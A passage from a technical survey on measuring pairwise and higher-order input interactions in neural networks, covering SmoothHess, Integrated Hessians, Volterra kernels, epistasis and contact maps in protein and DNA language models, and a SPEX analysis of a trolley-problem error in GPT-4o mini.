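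The function $f = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is the logical AND when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and a full-sized paired probe gives an interaction of 1. If the tester raises each input from 0 to only $h$, the interaction is $\text{ReLU}(2h - 1)$, which is zero for every $h$ up to 1/2. A small probe from the full input also gives zero, because lowering either input by $h$ lowers the output by $h$, and lowering both lowers it by $2h$. The full-sized probe detects the interaction because it crosses the line $a + b = 1$, where the function's two linear regions meet.

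In the cat experiments, the grey screen put the subunits exactly on such a crease, so the estimated second derivative grew without limit as the probe got weaker. A real image almost never lies exactly on a crease, so the estimate drops to zero instead.

The second derivatives also depend on which output is measured. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. Softmax is curved, so the probabilities of a ReLU network have non-zero second derivatives. But within one linear region, all of that curvature comes from softmax.

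### Averaging over noise

One remedy is to replace the network's output at an image $x_0$ with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_0 + \delta)\big],$$

where each entry of the displacement $\delta$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The averaging rounds off the creases, so $g$ has second derivatives everywhere. It has to come before the differentiation. Averaging the second derivatives of $f$ at the noisy copies gives zero, because a random image almost never falls on a crease.

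*Stein's lemma*, named after the statistician Charles Stein, makes it possible to find the derivatives of $g$ without differentiating the network. For a single input, the derivative of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_0+\delta)\,\delta_i]/\sigma^2$. This follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the bell curve at $\delta_i$ is $-\delta_i/\sigma^2$ times its height. Applying the same step to a second input gives

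$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_0+\delta)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j\big]}{\sigma^4} \qquad (i \neq j).$$

If $f$ is smooth, this also equals the mean of $f$'s mixed derivative over the noise. The right-hand side contains only outputs, so a tester can estimate it for a black box.

This mixed derivative is also twice the second-order Wiener kernel, or $2k_2(i,j)$. The Lee–Schetzen formula computes the kernel by dividing the same average by $2P^2$, where the power $P$ is $\sigma^2$. The factor of 2 again comes from the kernel's symmetry. Here the indices refer to pixels instead of time delays, and the average is over independent noisy images instead of over time.

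The match holds for the earlier example, $uv - \tfrac13 u^3 v$. Its mixed derivative is $1 - u^2$, which averages to $1 - P$ over the noise, and half of that is the Wiener kernel entry $(1-P)/2$. A Wiener kernel changes with the noise strength because stronger noise averages the derivative over a wider range of inputs.

The formula is also an average of paired probes. Four noisy copies that differ only in the signs of $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ lie at the corners of a rectangle centred on $x_0$, with sides $2|\delta_i|$ and $2|\delta_j|$. Multiplying by $\delta_i\delta_j$ gives the four responses the signs +, −, − and +, as in a paired probe. The estimate is therefore the interaction divided by the rectangle's area, averaged over many rectangles and many settings of the other pixels, with more weight on larger rectangles. If each input changes only by $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, this average is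 the pair's Walsh–Fourier coefficient divided by $\sigma^2$.

### SmoothHess

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) estimates the Hessian of the averaged function for trained ReLU networks. The method uses the network's *gradient*, the list of first derivatives with respect to every pixel, which deep-learning software computes in one backward pass through the network. It draws a displacement $\delta$, computes the gradient at $x_0 + \delta$, and multiplies every entry of $\delta$ by every entry of the gradient to fill a table. It then averages the tables from many displacements and divides by $\sigma^2$:

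$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \delta^{(m)}\,\big[\nabla f(x_0+\delta^{(m)})\big]^{\mathsf T}.$$

Finally, it averages each entry $(i,j)$ with entry $(j,i)$, because a Hessian is symmetric but an estimate of it from a finite sample usually isn't. Stein's lemma supplies one of the two derivatives and the backward pass supplies the other.

SmoothHess is therefore not a black-box method. The output-only formula appears as a step in Torop and colleagues' proof, but their experiments use gradients, which require far fewer samples. For a linear function of 784 pixels with equal weights, where every interaction is zero, the output-only formula needs nearly 1,600 times as many noisy copies as the gradient method to estimate one pair equally precisely, even after subtracting the baseline output. This is because the output varies with all 784 pixels, which adds noise to the estimate for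 any one pair, whereas each gradient entry isolates the effect of a single pixel.

Torop and colleagues found that adding the mirror image $-\delta$ of each displacement can speed up convergence. Like Schetzen's inverted pulses, the mirror images cancel the linear effects. But an estimate based only on outputs would still contain random variation from all the other pairs.

Torop and colleagues first tested SmoothHess on a two-input network they had trained to output $K x_1 x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, SmoothHess gave an interaction of about 2.5, the mean of the four values, except when the noise was very weak. This average is correct, but it doesn't match the interaction in any quadrant and has the wrong sign in one. Separate paired probes into the four quadrants would give all four values.

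The comparison method replaces every ReLU with SoftPlus, the smooth curve $\log(1+e^{\beta x})/\beta$, and computes the Hessian directly. A larger $\beta$ sharpens the curve's bend. As $\beta$ varied, the result passed through 2.5 without settling there. SoftPlus smooths each unit inside the network separately, so $\beta$ does not correspond to any fixed distance around the image.

Image classifiers have no known interactions to compare with, so Torop and colleagues tested predictions instead. They used the gradient and Hessian of the averaged function to build a second-order surrogate around a test image, then measured its mean squared error at random points within a given distance of the image. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table shows the errors in the predicted class's logit within a distance of 1. *SmoothGrad*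 uses only the gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the image, with no second-order terms.

| Surrogate | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |

Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad cut the error by a factor of four to six. The combination had the lowest error in all 18 tests, which covered three datasets, three distances, and either a logit or an internal unit. Torop and colleagues tried only three values of $\sigma$ for each test, but more than a hundred values of $\beta$ for SoftPlus. The ranking also held for a larger network, ResNet-101, on CIFAR-10.

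These results are good evidence that second-order terms describe something real about the networks, but weaker evidence about any particular pair of pixels, because the surrogate's error depends on the whole Hessian, including its diagonal. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a surrogate could predict well on average even if many individual entries in its Hessian were wrong.

The second-order terms helped less in choosing small image changes that alter the predicted class. When Torop and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 images by a distance of 0.4, 15.0% kept their predicted class with the second-order surrogate and 17.0% with SmoothGrad alone, a difference of four images out of 200. At a distance of 1, SmoothGrad did better, with no images keeping their class, compared with 4.5% for the surrogate. The unsmoothed Hessian of the probabilities, whose curvature comes from softmax, hardly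 helped. At a distance of 0.4, 32.5% of images kept their class with it, compared with 34.0% with the ordinary gradient.

Torop and colleagues also grouped pixels into 20 to 25 patches per image and added up the interactions between the pixels of each two patches. In a photograph of a car, the side mirror interacted positively with the front wheel. This sum is not what a tester would find by masking both patches. If the network's output were exactly quadratic, the interaction from masking patches $A$ and $B$ would be

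$$I = \sum_{p \in A}\sum_{q \in B} H_{pq}\,\Delta_p\,\Delta_q,$$

where $\Delta_p$ is the change in pixel $p$ when the mask covers it. Adding up the $H_{pq}$ alone gives the interaction from brightening every pixel in both patches by one unit. The two sums can have opposite signs if masking brightens some pixels and darkens others.

A better check on individual interactions came from two networks that predict lung function from a recording of a patient's breath. One network's filters spanned 20 time steps and the other's 200. SmoothHess found interactions mainly between nearby moments in the first network and between distant ones in the second, as their structure would suggest.

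The method is practical only for fairly small images because the table has one entry for every pair of inputs, or about $10^{10}$ entries for a typical ImageNet photograph. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating the strongest patterns in the table instead of every entry.

### Choosing the size of the noise

The noise level $\sigma$ plays the same role as the size of the changes in a paired probe. For $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ at the empty baseline, the mixed derivative of the averaged function is

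$$\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-1/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

| $\sigma$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Weak noise moves almost no copies across the crease, and it also increases the random error in the estimate because both formulas divide by a power of $\sigma$. Strong noise moves many copies across, but the averaging then spreads the crease's effect over a wide area.

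No single value of $\sigma$ is correct, because a network can have different interactions at different distances. Torop and colleagues trained a two-input network on data in which the interaction was 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond that. As the noise variance rose from 0.0001 to 1, the SmoothHess estimate moved from about 1 towards −5. Even stronger noise produced inputs outside the range of the training data, where the network's behaviour was arbitrary.

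When $d$ is large, a Gaussian displacement in $d$ dimensions almost always has length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so noise with $\sigma = r/\sqrt d$ tests the network at a distance of about $r$. In their prediction tests, Torop and colleagues tried 1/2, 3/4 and 1 times $r/\sqrt d$, and 3/4 did best on the validation images in all 18 cases.

For an MNIST image and a distance of 1, the rule gives $\sigma = 1/28$, or about 0.036. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black moves the image as far as adding this noise to every pixel. Masking a patch is a much larger change, so the accuracy of the surrogates in the table is weak evidence about the effect of masks. Noise strong enough to reach that distance would test the network mostly on grainy images unlike the original or the masked one. A paired probe with the actual masks avoids this problem and takes only four runs for two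 patches.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) had dealt with the zeros differently in *Explaining Explanations*. Their method, Integrated Hessians, replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus and adds up second derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The line can pass through a bend in the function even when the function is flat at both ends. They demonstrate this with a network that computes the parity of two inputs. Its output is flat around all four settings, so the Hessian at the input is zero, but Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both inputs are on. Replacing ReLU with a smooth unit is therefore not enough if the tester only examines the function close to one input.

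Integrated Hessians values add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, but they differ from the interaction in a paired probe. For the logical AND, $f = ab$, the interaction accounts for the whole change in output as both inputs go from 0 to 1. Integrated Hessians puts 1/4 in each of the four entries of its table, so half of the interaction is on the diagonal, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as the main effects of the separate inputs.

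The method can still rank pairs well. On simulated data with 20 interactions among ten inputs, it matched Shapley-based methods at identifying the strongest interactions and required far less computation. But it needs derivatives from inside the model, so it is not a black-box test either.

### Volterra kernels of trained networks

Other researchers have applied the Volterra series itself to neural networks. Wray and Green (1994), in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*, trained a small network to imitate another system and then read the system's kernels from the network's weights. The network had one hidden layer, whose unit $i$ computed $\tanh(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}x_j)$, and the output added up the units with weights $c_i$. Expanding each tanh as a Taylor series around its bias $b_i$ gives

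$$h_2(j,k) = \sum_i c_i\,\tfrac12\tanh''(b_i)\,w_{ij}\,w_{ik}.$$

Wray and Green tested the method on a simulated system that filtered its input and squared the result, so they knew the correct kernel. From 4,000 samples of input and output, the network gave a visibly more accurate kernel than an established method for Wiener kernels, and it predicted the response to new input almost perfectly. The comparison covers only this second-order system, for which the Volterra and Wiener kernels agree. They note that the Volterra series does not apply to non-analytic systems, which lack a convergent Taylor series. If ReLU units replaced the tanh units, the formula would give zero for every pair, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero at any non-zero bias.

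Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective*, extended the idea to deep convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole input. They proved that stacking Volterra series multiplies their orders, so two second-order layers can produce fourth-order terms, and ten can produce terms of order 1,024. For a small network with known weights and smooth, S-shaped (sigmoid) units, a series up to fifth order reproduced the output with an error below one millionth.

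That network has no second-order kernel at all, although it is smooth. The expansion of a sigmoid around zero is

$$\frac12 + \frac t4 - \frac{t^3}{48} + \frac{t^5}{480} - \cdots,$$

with no squared term, and the network's units have no biases to shift them away from zero. Its Hessian at the zero input is therefore zero, as in a ReLU network. A paired probe of finite size can still find an interaction, which comes from the third-order term.

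Li and colleagues also estimated kernels from outputs alone, by training a single linear layer to match a network's responses to random inputs. The layer's bias estimates the zero-order kernel and its weights estimate the first-order kernel. For a two-layer network, the estimated zero-order kernel was −0.41030, compared with −0.41024 when calculated from the network's own weights. The black-box method stopped at first order, so it did not measure interactions, and they left calculating higher-order kernels efficiently to future work. For a handwritten-digit classifier, they matched only the first six of nine layers, because fitting the whole network produced large errors.

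In *Agnostic eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Method Based on Volterra Series*, Contreras and Bocklitz (2023) trained a surrogate with three second-order Volterra layers to reproduce a classifier's outputs. This black-box method needs neither the classifier's weights nor correct labels. They used the surrogate to map which pixels mattered, but did not report interactions between pixels. Stacking three such layers can produce terms up to eighth order, so the interaction of two pixels is not simply a weight in one layer.

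One of Contreras and Bocklitz's findings still suggests an interaction. Their maps highlighted the riders in CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier recognised as horses. In new photographs of dogs with people, the classifier recognised the dogs when the people stood beside them, but called some of the dogs horses when the people were on top. A paired probe that masked the person, the animal, both and neither in turn would measure how much of the "horse" score depends on the combination. The surrogate's accuracy on these photographs is uncertain, because the paper gives the same six error values for CIFAR-10 as for a dataset of bacterial spectra, which is almost certainly a mistake.

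None of these three studies used paired probes to measure the second-order kernel of a trained image or language model. Kang and colleagues came closer with their coefficient for "never" and "fails", which is the two-state counterpart of an off-diagonal kernel entry.

More recent work has built Volterra series into networks instead of extracting them from trained ones. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *kVNN*, replace the linear filters of a convolutional layer with the sum

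$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{p}\sum_{i=1}^{M_r}\gamma_{r,i}\,(x^{\mathsf T}w_{r,i})^r,$$

where training sets the weights $w_{r,i}$ and $\gamma_{r,i}$. Each term needs only $d + 1$ weights for $d$ inputs, far fewer than a full higher-order kernel. In a later paper, *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks* (2026), they report 92.7% accuracy at recognising actions in video with third-order layers, compared with 90.3% for an earlier Volterra network of similar size. On ImageNet, substituting their layers for the convolutions in an existing classifier raised its accuracy from 81.3% to 81.6%.

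Products of inputs can be useful building blocks, but these results do not show which interactions an ordinary classifier has learned. Even in Yun and colleagues' networks, only the kernel of a single layer is easy to read. Its second-order entry for inputs $j$ and $k$ is the sum of $\gamma_{2,i}\,w_{2,i,j}\,w_{2,i,k}$ over the layer's quadratic terms, which has the same form as Wray and Green's formula. Beyond the first layer, $j$ and $k$ are outputs of earlier layers rather than pixels, so finding how two pixels interact requires expanding the whole stack of layers or testing the finished network.

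## DNA and protein language models tested by paired mutations

DNA and proteins can be written as sequences of letters, with four letters for the nucleotides of DNA (A, C, G and T) and twenty for the amino acids of proteins. Genomic and protein language models learn to predict the letters of a sequence from the letters around them. Like the words of a prompt, these letters can't change by small amounts. Unlike with the image classifiers, though, there is independent evidence about which inputs should interact, because letters far apart in a sequence can touch when the molecule folds, and laboratories have measured many of the folded shapes.

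### Double mutants

Biologists also use paired probes on the molecules themselves. The baseline is the *wild type*, the natural sequence. The experimenter measures two variants with one substitution each and the double mutant with both, and then calculates the *epistasis*:

$$E = w(\text{both}) - w(\text{first}) - w(\text{second}),$$

where $w$ is the difference between a variant's measurement and the wild type's. This is the usual interaction, with the baseline already subtracted from each measurement. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* applies the same formula to a model's predicted energies for GB1, a small antibody-binding part of a bacterial protein.

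With twenty letters, each position has 19 possible substitutions, so a pair of positions has 19 × 19 = 361 interactions instead of one. Their values depend on the reference letters. Suppose a protein works (output 1) only with glycine (G) at one position and valine (V) at another, and otherwise fails (output 0). For each of three references, the table below gives the measured interactions and their overall strength, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

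| Reference | Entry for G with V | G or V with another letter | Two other letters | Overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and V | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Two other letters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all letters | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

All three tables describe the same function, and physicists call the choice between them a *gauge*. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a family of gauges. The family includes the wild-type gauge, which measures every change from one sequence, and the zero-sum gauge, which measures changes from the average over all letters. With two letters per position, these correspond to zero–one and plus–minus coding.

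They applied the gauges to data from Wu and colleagues, who had measured the antibody binding of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions of GB1. A model with single-letter and pair terms explained 82% of the variance. In the zero-sum gauge, the wild type scores 4.47 above the average sequence on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and pairs contribute 2.15 of that, almost half. The largest pair contribution, 1.25, comes from glycine at position 41 with valine at position 54. In the wild-type gauge, all these contributions are zero by definition.

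When Posfai and colleagues instead used sequences with glycine at position 41 as the reference, the largest pair terms all involved replacing that glycine, and these terms roughly cancelled the effects of changes elsewhere. Losing the glycine typically destroys binding, so further changes make little difference.

### Epistasis from the measuring scale

An interaction of this kind may come from the measurement instead of from contact between particular amino acids. A protein that no longer binds can't bind any less, so a second harmful mutation seems harmless. Similarly, the fraction of protein molecules that are folded levels off near both 0 and 1, so an experiment that measures this fraction will show epistasis even if the mutations' effects on the energy that keeps the protein folded add perfectly.

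To correct for this, researchers fit the sequence effects and the shape of the scale together:

$$y = g\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the letter at position $i$, the $\theta$ terms add up to a hidden quantity such as an energy, and $g$ is a curve that converts this quantity into the measurement. Distinguishing a bend in $g$ from an interaction takes many pairs of mutations, not just one, because all pairs share the same curve, whereas a contact between two amino acids affects only the variants that contain both. If $g$ is too flexible, it could still fit some effects that are really interactions.

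If $g$ is strictly increasing, an additive mutation effect shifts both the hidden quantity and the measurement in the same direction in every sequence. A mutation that is helpful in one sequence and harmful in another is therefore evidence of an interaction for any such $g$, provided the reversal exceeds the experimental error.

In *Simplicity of protein sequence function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton re-analysed 20 datasets, using a simple curve to account for the limited range of the measurements. Single-letter effects, pair interactions and the curve together explained a median of 96% of the variance, and more than 92% in every dataset.

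### One substitution, many pairs

Testing every double mutant of a protein with 300 amino acids would take about 16 million model runs. With a model that predicts all positions at once, a shortcut is to change one letter of the sequence and record how the predictions change at every other position.

Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the original letters at two positions, and $a$ and $b$ the alternatives. Write $p(b \mid a)$ for the predicted probability of $b$ at the second position when the first contains $a$ and the rest of the sequence is unchanged. Write $p(a,b)$ for the probability of the whole sequence with those two letters. If the predictions come from one joint distribution over sequences, then

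$$\frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b_0 \mid a)} = \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a,b_0)},$$

because the two conditional probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. Taking logarithms and subtracting the same expression for the original letter $a_0$ gives

$$\log\frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b_0 \mid a)} - \log\frac{p(b \mid a_0)}{p(b_0 \mid a_0)} = \log p(a,b) - \log p(a,b_0) - \log p(a_0,b) + \log p(a_0,b_0).$$

The right-hand side is the interaction of the two substitutions in the log probability of the sequence. The left-hand side, the change in log odds, needs only two model runs, one with the original sequence and one with a single substitution. The same two runs also give that substitution's interaction with every letter at every other position, so 5,701 runs cover all the pairs in a sequence of 300 amino acids.

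The logarithmic scale is also less arbitrary here than in a laboratory measurement. If all interactions between two positions are zero on this scale, the letters at those positions are statistically independent given the rest of the sequence.

The derivation assumes that a model's predictions at different positions are all consistent with a single joint distribution, but the usual training doesn't guarantee this. If they were consistent, changing the first position and reading the prediction at the second would give the same interaction as changing the second and reading the first. In practice the two results can differ, so researchers average them or take the larger. The derivation also requires the model to predict the target letter from the other letters alone, but researchers usually leave the target letter visible.

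Models that read from left to right define a joint distribution, but they predict each position only from the positions before it. A change therefore affects only later predictions, and the shortcut measures the interaction in the probability of the sequence up to the target, not of the whole sequence.

### Nucleotide dependency maps

In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) applied the shortcut to 14 genomic language models. They replaced each nucleotide with each of the three alternatives and recorded the change in the log odds of all four nucleotides at every other position. They scored each pair of positions by the largest absolute change. The odds compare one nucleotide with the other three combined, so the second input in this paired probe has two states, "this nucleotide" and "any other".

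Transfer RNA gave a clear test because it is a short molecule that folds back on itself, pairing letters from distant parts of the sequence, A with T (U in the RNA itself) and C with G. In one yeast transfer RNA, the T at position 1 pairs with the A at position 72. When the researchers changed the T to an A, the odds at position 72 changed most for T, the letter that restores the pair. Across 172 yeast transfer RNAs, the scores recovered the known pairs almost perfectly. Masking a letter and computing gradients both worked less well than replacing the letter. A mask only removes information, whereas replacing the letter also tests which partner would fit the new one.

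A broader test used RiNALMo, a model trained on 36 million RNA sequences, and 3,865 known structures from nine RNA families. For most families, a true contact typically outscored a randomly chosen non-contact more than 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that the scores are related to contacts, but a high-scoring pair isn't always a contact. An RNA of 100 letters has 4,950 pairs, nearly all of them non-contacts, so at 90% an average contact still ranks below almost 500 non-contacts. Specialised structure predictors did better on these standard pairs.

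The dependency scores were more useful for contacts that break the standard pairing rules or appear only in the three-dimensional fold. Such a contact outscored a non-contact 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a version of RiNALMo trained on standard structure diagrams, which leave out these contacts. The maps also pointed to four previously undescribed structures in the bacterium *E. coli*, and the researchers' chemical experiments supported them.

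Scores for single mutations usually compare the model's probability for the new letter with its probability for the original one at the same position. They don't measure how much the rest of the sequence depends on that letter. In a yeast gene's control region, the model predicted a protein-binding site and a run of As or Ts with similar confidence. Only the binding site appeared as a dense block in the dependency map, because changing any of its letters altered the predictions for the others. Across 8,635 mutations in nine human control regions, a mutation's average effect on the predictions at all other positions predicted its measured effect on gene activity better than the single-position score did. On a database of disease-causing mutations, the average again outperformed the single-position score but not older measures of how well evolution has preserved each letter.

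Some interactions in the maps had no physical counterpart. When a stretch of DNA occurred twice, each letter depended on its copy because the models had learned to recognise duplication. One family of models reads DNA in blocks of six letters, so its maps contained 6 × 6 squares whether or not the letters were related. Models trained only on human DNA largely missed the structure of human transfer RNA, while models trained on many species found at least part of it. A paired probe measures what a model has learned, so a missing interaction may mean only that the model never learned it.

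### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues had earlier developed the method for proteins in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024). Their *categorical Jacobian* substitutes each of the twenty amino acids at each position and records the change in the model's raw scores for all twenty amino acids at every position. This gives a table of $L \times 20 \times L \times 20$ numbers for a protein of length $L$. They centred the table, which removes the dependence on the reference letters, and made it symmetric. They then reduced each pair's 20 × 20 block to one number, the square root of the sum of squares, and subtracted the part that the two positions' averages could explain.

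The log probability of a *Potts model*, the standard statistical model of pairs in related proteins, is a sum of single-letter terms and pair terms. The categorical Jacobian therefore returns the pair terms exactly, whatever the rest of the sequence. This let Zhang and colleagues use the same method to compare the neural network ESM-2 with a simple pair model fitted to an alignment of each protein's relatives. In such alignments, amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution.

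The test covered 1,431 proteins and used the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs in each, counting only pairs more than 24 positions apart. On average, 80% of ESM-2's pairs were true contacts, compared with 67% for the pair model. A predictor trained on known contacts and attached to ESM-2 reached 87%. All the proteins had more than 1,000 known relatives, which favours all these methods. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replicated the contact results for ESM-2.

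Step size also affected the results here. The network receives each amino acid as a list of zeros with a single 1, so a tester with access to that list can change it slightly. A pair model gives the same answer for any step size, but in ESM-2, small steps hardly affected the output, larger steps gave better contact maps, and replacing the whole amino acid gave the best ones.

The pair tables of ESM-2 also depend on the rest of the sequence, unlike those of a Potts model. Zhang and colleagues masked everything except two interacting segments and then revealed their neighbours one at a time. They used the trained contact predictor instead of the pair tables because it is faster. In one protein, the predicted contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and complete with 14. Among pairs of nearby segments whose contact reappeared, 82% regained more than half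 of the predicted contact in a single step. A paired probe with most of the protein masked would have missed these contacts.

### A renamed alphabet

Contacts recovered this way agree with known structures, but the agreement doesn't show how the model finds them. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, renamed the amino acids consistently within each protein family, for example by writing every A as an L. This preserves every statistical relationship between positions, and a Potts-type model returned exactly the same contacts. A version of ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts on average across nine proteins. When Batra and Keluskar swapped letters only among chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

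The number of changed letters does not explain the difference. In one protein, exchanging letters within the groups changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved about 1%.

Batra and Keluskar conclude that protein language models rely on the identities of the amino acids and not purely on statistics of how positions vary together. The test is less decisive for ESM-2, which takes one sequence at a time as input and so can't infer the new alphabet. It would fail even if its weights contained the correct pair statistics in the usual letters. MSA Transformer provides stronger evidence because it receives the whole renamed family, as the Potts-type model does, and still kept only 15% of its contacts. For both models, the interactions measured by the shortcut describe behavior near natural sequences and do not hold for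 renamed ones.

A tester who can look inside the model may not need the paired design. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, averaged a few of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions. With this average, a single run of the model matched or beat the categorical Jacobian at predicting contacts in all but the smallest of the models that read in both directions. Choosing the heads required as few as ten proteins with known contacts. Both methods lost the contact signal in the two left-to-right models tested.

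### When pairs are not enough

Pairs explain a high share of the variance in protein experiments, which is encouraging, but how much this means depends on how many letters are possible at each position. For a function that needs three particular letters at once, the best model with single and pair terms explains 86% of the variance if each position has two equally likely letters. With twenty equally likely letters, it explains only 14%, because the required pairs are rarer and the third letter is usually wrong even when a pair is right. It is therefore harder for a pairwise model to fit well across all twenty letters by averaging over a three-way effect.

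Some sequences depend mainly on combinations larger than pairs. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* analyses a short stretch of bacterial RNA that helps start protein production. For three neighbouring positions, third-order interactions explained an average of 8.4% of the total variance per position, compared with 4.8% for pairs and 2.6% for single letters.

Higher-order interactions can also be measured, but this takes many model outputs. *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models* (Tsui and Aghazadeh, 2024) uses a method that searches for a small number of large Fourier coefficients of any order. With ten variable positions, the method needed 7 million ESM-2 outputs out of about $10^{13}$ possible. The recovered interactions explained 72% of the variance in one test and 66% in another.

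It is less clear whether models retain the higher-order interactions found in experiments. In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) trained small networks on GB1 variants with at most two mutations and tested them on variants with three or four. Without triple mutants, the training data can't determine a third-order interaction, so any success depends on how the network extrapolates. Deeper networks recovered third-order interactions better, but predictions of fourth-order interactions from their last layer were still worse than guessing the average.

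In *ORBIT-FMIB*, a follow-up study on ESM-2, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026) at first found that information about third- and fourth-order interactions faded more in the later layers than information about single letters and pairs. When they repeated all 1,395 fits with the same code, data and random seeds, the gap shrank from 0.107 to 0.017, and its direction depended on how they evaluated the fits. They leave open whether the higher-order information fades more.

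Benchmarks of mutation effects provide little evidence about whether a model captures interactions, because a method can do well on them without any. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores a multiple mutant by adding the scores of its separate substitutions, all calculated from the wild type, so the predicted epistasis is always zero. Its combined model still beat the official comparison methods on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 mutation experiments, including on variants with five or more changes.

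A model can also predict multiple mutants poorly because it is wrong about a single position, so poor predictions do not prove that it is missing interactions. *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* tested three models on an enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. All three predicted single mutations moderately well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.45, but their predictions for multiple mutants correlated negatively with the measurements. One of them, EVmutation, has explicit pair terms. Substitutions at position 323 were harmful in every combination, which the models had failed to predict. When the researchers removed the variants with a change at that position, EVmutation's correlation for multiple mutants rose from −0.30 to +0.24, so much of its apparent failure on combinations was an error about one position.

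## A language model's wrong answer traced to a combination of words

Much of one rubisco model's error came from a single position, although the model had seemed to fail on combinations of mutations. The opposite mistake is possible with a prompt, where a test that scores words one at a time may attribute an error to one word when it depends on several. Kang and colleagues describe a possible example in their 2025 paper on SPEX (Spectral Explainer), a method that searches for interactions among the words of a prompt using only the model's outputs.

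### The altered trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. Kang and colleagues wrote a version without the dilemma, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, the lever can switch its direction, and pulling it may strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. The model must answer "true" or "false" to the statement "You should not pull the lever." The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "false" 92.1% of the time. The version they tested dates from 18 July 2024, so the case illustrates the method but isn't evidence about current models.

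They first scored the words with SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP treats the words as players in a game whose score is the model's output, and gives each word its *Shapley value*. To calculate this value, imagine revealing the words of a fully masked prompt one by one in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when it appears, averaged over all possible orders. In terms of the zero–one coefficients $m_S$,

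$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m_S}{|S|},$$

so SHAP divides every interaction equally among its members. A word that takes part in a four-way AND worth 1 gets a score of 1/4, and so does a word that adds 1/4 entirely on its own. SHAP therefore does not ignore interactions, as a single probe from one baseline can, but its scores do not reveal which words act together.

For the trolley prompt, SHAP scored both uses of "trolley" as the most harmful. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" formed a fourth-order interaction that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem, in which these words usually occur together.

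In a follow-up test reported in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms. Changing only "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answers, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

### The missing replacement

These two results don't establish an interaction, because the comparison needs a third prompt, one that replaces "pulling" and "lever" but keeps "trolley". Butler and colleagues do not mention such a test. Let $x$ be its failure rate, and treat the two uses of "trolley" as one input and the other two words as the second input. The paired probe then gives approximately

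$$I = 0 - 0.92 - x + 0.92 = -x.$$

The missing failure rate is thus the size of the interaction. If $x$ is near zero, "pulling" and "lever" account for the whole improvement and "trolley" is irrelevant. If $x$ is near 0.92, the model fails whenever either group of words remains, which is a strong interaction. Measuring log odds instead of failure rates would not settle whether the words interact. If the two replacements had additive effects on the log odds, and replacing "trolley" did almost nothing, then replacing "pulling" and "lever" alone would still have to fix nearly all the failures.

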